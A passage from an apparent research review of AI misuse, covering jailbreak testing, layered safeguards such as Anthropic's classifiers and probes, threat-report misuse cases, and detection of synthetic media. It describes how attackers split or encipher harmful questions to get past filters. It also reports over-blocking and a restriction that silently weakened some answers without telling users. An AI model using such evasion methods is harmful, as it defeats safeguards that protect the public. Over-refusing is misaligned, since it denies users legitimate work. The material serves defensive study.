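GAO's results differ from FAR.AI's, which showed no universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT. Different model versions may explain a little of the gap, since GAO worked in the spring and FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreak for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, around the end of June. The tests' different definitions of failure explain more of it. GAO's staff needed only one workable plan from each service and could rephrase, change their approach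 and try again for hours. FAR.AI sent fixed prompts with at most a scripted follow-up, and a jailbreak had to work on 54 of 72 requests to count. A model could therefore resist all 1,500 of FAR.AI's jailbreaks by that standard and still give a workable plan to someone who kept trying with one scenario.

GAO's requests also differed from FAR.AI's. Much of what GAO obtained was planning information about targets, locations, timing and methods. Many questions that go into such a plan look harmless individually, and FAR.AI had excluded such questions from the technical half of its test. GAO's result is good evidence that persistence works against all four services. We can't use it to rank them, because GAO tested each service on only one scenario and its results table lists them as Platforms A to D.

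A jailbreak success rate measured with single prompts is a poor guide to the rate in conversations of several turns. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026) measured both and found gaps of up to 55 percentage points, for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the gap was 35 points in the opposite direction.

Even a low success rate per attempt adds up. Gray Swan, a company that pays the public to attack AI models, publishes the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, gave way to 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

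1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts, and at 5.7% after about 12. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which real ones aren't. The same trick may fail fifty times for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer tries. The company may also ban the account before any attempt succeeds.

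### Hours of expert work

To account for persistent attackers, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak using any methods they like. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, defines a universal jailbreak, without using a fixed percentage, as a reusable method for getting accurate help with a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model.

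Davies reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The experts still broke every system they tested, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant, with capability scores accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the progress to engineering effort, which is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that one capable model can be easy to break and another very hard.

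Davies gave these figures when GPT-5 was new, so they do not describe the models of late 2026. The time experts need to break a system is also hard to reproduce, because it depends on who the experts are and what they already know about the system. But expert testing is closer to what a skilled attacker would do than a fixed set of prompts is, and the time taken can still distinguish between two systems that both eventually break. A developer has far more chance to notice an attack that takes seven hours than one that takes ten minutes.

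### How good the answers are

Graders can pass a reply that is wrong. FAR.AI's labellers, who were not specialists in weapons or disease, judged whether a reply was specific and usable but did not check its accuracy. This matters because earlier researchers had found a "jailbreak tax", meaning that a model may answer worse when it also has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role.

Zhu and colleagues measured the tax by applying 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional testers or from people paid to report weaknesses to Anthropic. If a₀ is a model's accuracy without a jailbreak and aⱼ its accuracy with one, the loss is

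(a₀ − aⱼ) / a₀

For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as an attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger one, lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Much of the difference arises because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the text into a cipher, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Boundary Point Jailbreaking leaves the question itself readable, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

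Jailbreaks reduced performance more on hard reasoning than on recall. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needs the least. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, step-by-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average. The loss may therefore still hamper someone who wants an AI agent to carry out a complicated project, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a few correct facts from a strong model. The study covers only Claude models, but the trend is clear enough that a tester should assume a successful jailbreak of a leading model yields competent help.

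### Results that change

Resistance to jailbreaks can change quickly between versions of a model, and not always for the better. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology, where expert-built ones had worked on Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 was about as weak or weaker in the other four domains. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), by F5, a security company that attacks models with its own methods, also placed Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its ranking when the model entered in August. A later F5 ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, places Grok 4.7 third for security. The two rankings don't use FAR.AI's universal criterion, so they can't show how much Grok 4.7 would cost to break on FAR.AI's scale, but anyone quoting the $58 figure should say which version of Grok it applies to.

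A company can also raise its score by refusing too much. FAR.AI included no harmless requests in its test, and Anthropic's outer safeguards blocked all 360 plain requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model generated anything. A service that blocked every question about chemistry would have done equally well in that domain. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index of 56 models launched in December, tries to correct for this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which carries more weight, with the share of similar harmless ones it answers. The testers run open-weight models without outer filters, since an attacker would do the same.

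The rate at which a service refuses harmless requests can change within weeks, so a test done at launch may soon be out of date. In October 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, began regularly testing models from ten developers on the same 542 biology prompts. Most scores in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) stayed flat, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

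Testing only the finished product can hide a weak layer of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with its full safeguards and with the outer biological classifiers switched off. One set of requests asked for help evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused these requests, but an updated version that OpenAI then supplied refused all of them. With full safeguards, the system refused them all both before and after the update, so testing only the full system would not have revealed the weakness.

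## How deployed safeguards work and what misuse gets through

A company that runs its own model can put several safeguards around it, so a request that gets past one may still fail at the next.

### One request through the layers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past an earlier generation of Anthropic's safeguards by disguising harmful questions and answers. For example, a user might scatter pieces of a question about making a dangerous substance across a page of ordinary computer code, then ask the model to put the question together, answer it, and write the answer in a disguised format.

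An input classifier checks the prompt before the model replies. It may pass a harmful question that has been split into pieces, since each piece looks harmless. The model can still refuse, though probably less reliably than if the question were asked plainly. To answer, the model has to reassemble the question, and if it reasons in writing, it may spell the question out. A classifier that checks the reasoning can then catch it. Developers can also attach a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's activations instead of its text. Timm and colleagues recommend both reasoning classifiers and probes, in addition to separate filters on the prompt and the reply.

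An output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Disguised text may get past this check too if the classifier receives only the reply.

Account monitoring is slower, but it can draw on repeated behavior, and fifty variations of a strange prompt from one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single prompt. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, detection tools, staff and outside partners identify suspicious activity, and investigators work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who it was. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its filters.

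Verified access loosens the filters for some customers. The company checks that a customer is, for example, a working biologist, and then allows that customer to ask questions it would block from others.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much protection some of these layers add, using a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had paid to attack its system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with trained refusals to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for anything very harmful.

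### When two layers miss the same thing

The chance that a harmful request gets past two layers, A and B, is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

If two safeguard layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, 1% of those requests get through both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second layer misses everything the first misses, 10% get through and the second layer adds no protection. Real pairs fall somewhere between these cases, and attackers push them towards the second by searching for prompts that get past both layers.

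Layers that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Two text classifiers agreed with each other more closely than a probe agreed with the larger version of either kind of text classifier, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

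*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was best in every case. Well-chosen combinations gave much better protection with little loss of usefulness. The study covers only attacks that use a single prompt, and its main comparison used two older models that are easy to break. It is therefore stronger evidence for combining defences in general than for any particular combination.

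### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are unusually well documented. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, it listed purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. A model with no training in refusal then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a model invented further attacks. The team added a pool of harmless text and trained the classifiers on all of it. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and repeat the process.

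After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. This safeguard also depends on the software around the classifier. During testing, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had been triggered, and one attacker's report looked at first like a universal jailbreak.

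Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get a guarded prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody submitted a method that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

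A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. The team tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks of kinds left out of the training data. The model blocked over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The classifiers raised the share of users' conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, the human attackers in the paper spent their thousands of hours only on the prototype, not on this version with the low refusal rate.

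Later attacks on a system with the same design did succeed. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if it got real answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found 13, four of which got answers to all eight. The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

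The team's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which assesses the reply together with the prompt, so that a disguise explained in the prompt no longer hides the answer. This took 50% more computing than the older design. To bring the cost down, the team put a cheap check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final system the cheap check is a probe, which computes

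score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed a. The team estimates that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

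| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in compute is the best supported of these results. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design, but they measured 0.073% for that design themselves, so the improvement is much smaller than the comparison suggests. The evidence on resistance to attack is also thin, because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per query, a gap this favourable to the newer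 one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools, also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of its flags that are right is

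95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise the share only to about 16%.

A company therefore can't sensibly ban everyone whose request sets off the filter. It can instead stop the reply, pass the request to a weaker model, or wait for more evidence. In this example, a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.95 / 0.005 = 190. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 53, and a second, independent flag would make them about 3.6 to 1. But flags on one person's questions are seldom independent. A virologist's questions may all set off the filter for the same reason, in which case twenty flags provide little more evidence of harm than one.

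### What over-blocking costs

The average refusal rate can be low even when a filter often refuses a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. If chemistry made up 1% of conversations and accounted for the entire 0.38-point increase, the filter would refuse 38% of chemistry conversations. Filters can also wrongly block harmless requests more often in some dialects and languages than in others.

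When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it accepted a very high rate of false alarms from the model's biology filter. The filter blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company reasoned that it would otherwise have to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results then reached Fable far more often. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

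Fable's users could at least see when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that a different restriction, on help with AI research, weakened the model's answers without any notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who gets a deliberately weak answer may think it is the best the model can do and has no reason to ask for access.

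Over-blocking also reportedly hampered public health work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The article includes no first-hand account from the researchers and doesn't give the number affected or the length of any delay, so the extent of the disruption is unknown. The outbreak appears to be the one on the cruise ship M/V Hondius. The CDC ended its response to that outbreak in late June (CDC, 2026).

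Some ordinary users described similar trouble in an online discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. One wrote that Claude answered questions about the virus but flagged the chat once the subject turned to developing a vaccine. The posts are anonymous and weak evidence on their own, but they fit the way such filters work. Vaccine research is "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen.

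Verified access is the companies' main answer to this problem. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The program relies on checking who sends a request, which is easier than judging the request by its text, but it leaves out students, amateurs and anyone else who can't prove a professional need.

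### Why the layers fail for open-weight models

Almost none of these layers protects an open-weight model. A user who runs it privately can leave out the classifiers and the probe, and the developer has no account to monitor or ban and no way to verify who is asking. Only the trained refusals come with the model, and they are easy to remove. The developer cannot recall the copies when someone finds a new weakness. Filtering the pretraining data is one of the few protections that remain.

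Users can also combine models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a platform that gave researchers covert access to American models. Its developer programmed it to send biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. In another case, a developer in China who was building targeting software for attacks on air defences used Claude and also connected the software to a model on an internal network. A company's safeguards reduce the danger only to the extent that its model is better than the alternatives available to banned users.

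### What the chatbot added: fraud and influence

What a misused model adds is its marginal uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

Threat reports describe what offenders did with a model but rarely include good evidence of what they could have done without it, for example with a search engine, a hired programmer or another company's model. Companies also see only part of each operation and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, so they can't show how common misuse is.

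Chatbots seem to have given fraudsters extra labour and fluent language more than new methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and manipulative messages, and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. They also ran a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. OpenAI estimates the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though its evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key driver of this one. The gang could probably handle more victims with fewer fluent staff by using ChatGPT.

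A second gang used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. The gang most often asked for translations, including replies in "American English", but also used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. A competent forger could have made the card, so here too the gain was in speed and convenience.

One influence operation provides rare evidence of what happens after a model refuses a request. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and used other AI models, so one chatbot's refusal was a small obstacle. OpenAI also found that some AI-written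 posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the text.

### What it added: hacking and weapons

The evidence of uplift is stronger for hacking. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which takes more skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small gap is consistent with AI supplying expertise the beginners lacked. But Anthropic had no comparable group working without AI, and it selected accounts with enough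 detail to analyse.

Experts mostly gained speed and scale. Anthropic's September report describes a group whose activity was consistent with a known Russian espionage operation. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrote and tested the software until the products no longer detected it. The group already knew how to build such tools, but the automation threatened to take away the time defenders usually gain when they learn to recognise one. In a separate criminal operation, attackers collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

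In the report's weapons cases, Claude mainly contributed engineering help. A group in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions so that none showed the whole project. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. The group already had hardware, access to materials and some expertise, and Claude supplied scarce programming labour. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that it could run without Claude.

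### What it added: individual offenders

Criminal investigations can show more about individuals, because police may recover both the chat history and evidence of what else the offender knew. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Federal prosecutors charged another man with supplying ammonium nitrate for the bomb. They alleged that the bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosions using ammonium nitrate and fuel. Such mixtures have been public knowledge for decades, and the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber used one. The chatbot may have saved the Palm Springs bomber some research time, but he still needed another source for the ammonium nitrate.

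Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He served in the US Army's special forces, so he probably already had relevant training. Chatbots seem to have made more of a difference in a Tokyo case, where a man with no background in information technology used them to create malicious software. The Tokyo District Court gave him a suspended sentence in October 2024.

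The Next Web reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. But accurate answers don't prove uplift, because the information may already be public, as was the information in the attack plans that GAO's staff obtained.

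### What it added: biology

Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists, and the company does not accuse them of intending harm. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting highly dangerous bird flu viruses to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two weak ones for this work, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model would have given.

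In another case, the stronger model, Opus 5, did help. In about an hour, it drafted a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research would look for genes that disable an immune defence and show that deleting one weakens the virus. The classifiers let the application through because its stated aim was to make a virus less harmful, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

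Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell a user's intent in work like this, and that the company can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to verified users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such programmes, but its cases support its claim about classifiers. They also show that checking credentials would not be enough, since many of these users had genuine scientific posts. A company would need to judge the institution as well as the person, and keep enough data to notice when the work changed.

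## How synthetic media is made and how well people can spot it

Most tools that generate images and video are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce the image or video. Software for copying faces and voices often works differently, but it too has become cheap and easy to use. In most experiments, people distinguish synthetic media from genuine recordings only somewhat better than by guessing.

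### How a diffusion model makes a picture

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho et al., 2020) showed that diffusion models could produce high-quality images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu et al., 2024) lists later uses, including video, protein design and weather forecasting.

Training begins with a real image, whose pixel values are x₀. The software draws random noise ε from a bell curve and mixes it in. In the notation of *Lightening Anything in Medical Images* (2024), which applies the method to medical images, the image at step t is

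xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

Here ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so the image goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.8, ᾱₜ is 0.25 and the noise is −1, then the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866, or about −0.47.

A neural network then receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the squared error

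L = ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

over a huge number of images and noise levels. According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), this simple objective gives better pictures than the one in the original work on diffusion, and other researchers have widely adopted it.

Anyone who knows the noise can recover the picture by rearranging the first formula. In the example, (−0.466 + 0.866) / 0.5 gives 0.8. But when an image is almost all noise, many pictures could lie underneath, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, which is a blur. To generate a picture, the software therefore starts from pure noise and removes only part of the predicted noise at a time. It feeds the slightly clearer image back to the network for a new prediction and repeats. Early steps settle the layout, and later ones fill in details such as hair and skin texture.

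A text prompt steers each step. Developers train the network on captioned images and sometimes leave the caption out, so that it learns to predict noise both with a caption c and without one. During generation, the software commonly combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) + w × [ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε_θ(xₜ, t)]

The part in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. Setting w above 1 exaggerates this difference, so the pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

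Video models remove noise from many frames together, so a face or a car stays the same from one frame to the next. Many compress the video first to reduce computation. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, report that one such model, LTX-Video, makes five seconds of video in two seconds on a high-end chip. Some tools work from text alone, while others animate a still picture.

### Copying a particular person

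Early face-swapping programs needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of both people. They trained one network to reduce a face to its pose, expression and lighting, and a second to rebuild a particular person's face from that summary. To make the swap, the program fed the summary of one person's face to the network that rebuilt the other's. Newer programs use a network already trained on many faces, which can extract a person's identity from a single clear photograph.

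Voice cloning has changed in the same way. A speech model trained on many speakers turns a short sample into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then reads any text aloud in that voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. They gave the service two recordings of each person, and the clips in their study averaged about five seconds.

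Placing someone in an entirely new scene is harder, because a general image model has probably never seen a private person. Users of open-weight models solve this with small add-on training files, usually made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The method freezes the model's large tables of parameters and trains only a small correction to them. If W is one of those tables, the model uses

W + B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B and an A that are eight numbers wide hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. So little is enough because the model already knows how faces, bodies and light behave, and the file only has to add what is distinctive about one person. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reports in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual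 Abuse* (2026) that offenders can imitate a specific child with as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes of training.

Editing tools inside mainstream chatbots have since removed most of the remaining need for skill. A user uploads a photograph and describes the change in ordinary words, without having to train a file or use special hardware. Some of these tools build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) used ChatGPT to make new pictures of celebrities from photographs of them, and suggests that the best-known faces come out best because the training data contains more pictures of them. Chatbot companies can refuse a request or block an account, but Bengio and colleagues note that many tools for making synthetic media are free or cheap, need no expertise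 and allow anonymous use.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

Researchers usually show people genuine and generated items in equal numbers and ask which is which. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a test has 50 genuine clips and 50 fakes. Someone who tosses a coin will get about 25 of each right, or 50%. Someone who calls every clip genuine will get all 50 genuine clips right and every fake wrong, which is also 50%. More generally, a person who can't tell the difference and answers "fake" a share q of the time has an expected accuracy of

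0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

An accuracy of 50% on a balanced test therefore means guessing, whatever the person's habits.

Two further measures separate ability from habit. Let H be the share of fakes that people call fake, and F the share of genuine items that they call fake, which is the false positive rate. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell fakes from genuine items. The value of c is positive when people lean towards answering "genuine" and negative when they lean towards "fake".

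In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The participants recognised 61.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the genuine clips. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.64 and a response bias (c) of about 0.03, so participants had some ability to tell fake clips from genuine ones and almost no tendency to favour either answer.

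### Results for faces, voices and video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of work up to 2024, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an accuracy of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The overall confidence interval and those for each medium all included 50%, the level of chance. A newer meta-analysis of still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covered 13,197 people and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which is above chance, though results varied a great deal between studies.

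People's accuracy at spotting AI-generated portraits has varied widely between recent experiments. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 54% on portraits from Midjourney. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2% on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Participants in the second study had four practice trials with feedback, and many reported that a painting-like look gave the fakes away. The choice of pictures probably matters most. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the share of people who recognised a generated image ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the image, so a researcher could get a very different average by choosing different images.

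Cloned voices are more consistently convincing. Barrington and colleagues asked 304 listeners whether two recordings came from the same person, without telling them that some voices were artificial. The listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, but they rarely confused two similar real voices. A separate group of 300, who knew that some voices were artificial, recognised 61% of the clones as artificial.

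Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made voice clones from about four minutes of speech each, and their 50 listeners could not reliably tell the clones from real voices. Listeners called real voices human 62% of the time when the other voices were clones, but 81% of the time in a separate experiment with less realistic artificial voices. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, so listeners might have more clues in an ordinary phone call.

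How well people spot AI video depends heavily on the generator. Sarfraz and colleagues tested 87 people on 36 silent clips. Viewers recognised as AI-generated 79% of the clips that LTX-Video had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from text. Part of that gap may come from the particular clips, since there were only six of each type. The researchers describe a general bias towards answering "AI", but judging by their overall percentages, viewers gave that answer slightly less than half the time. Viewers did mistake most of the genuine nature footage for AI.

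*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a harder kind of fake, in which nine generators each continued a scene from the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Twenty reviewers recognised 60% of the fakes overall but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0. They mistook only 23% of the genuine clips for fakes, so even with Seedance 2.0 they did better than guessing (d′ of about 0.5). However, 633 of the fakes fooled all five people who judged them.

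The table puts the studies on one scale by applying the formula for d′ to their overall percentages.

| Study | Material | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Images of people | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis video | 60% | 72% | 1.0 |
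| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday video | 62% | 63% | 0.6 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature video | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |

### Training, warnings and confidence

Training and other aids help somewhat. Accuracy averaged 65.1% in the experiments that Diel and colleagues pooled on ways to improve detection, which included practice with feedback and help from AI, and Stockner and colleagues give a figure of 62.2% for such experiments on faces. But *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) describes the results of such efforts as mixed. Lessons may also go out of date. Much of the training on faces has used pictures from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, and Kim and Kim caution that the clues in those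 pictures may not carry over to newer generators. Talent also matters, as *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition were better at spotting AI-generated faces than 381 people with ordinary ability.

Warnings have modest effects on detection. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels raised the share of people who identified AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. A warning about a specific clip does more to change what people think of it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), people warned about a deepfake rated it as less reliable and more likely to be fake. But a clip can keep some of its influence even after such a warning. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite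 transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) found this in three experiments with deepfakes of people confessing to a crime or a moral lapse.

Confidence is a poor guide to ability, at least for video. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants expected to get 59% of the clips right but got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. People who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, but they also overrated themselves by more. In Kim and Kim's easier test, however, confident people tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41 among phone users).

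### Laboratory tests and ordinary viewing

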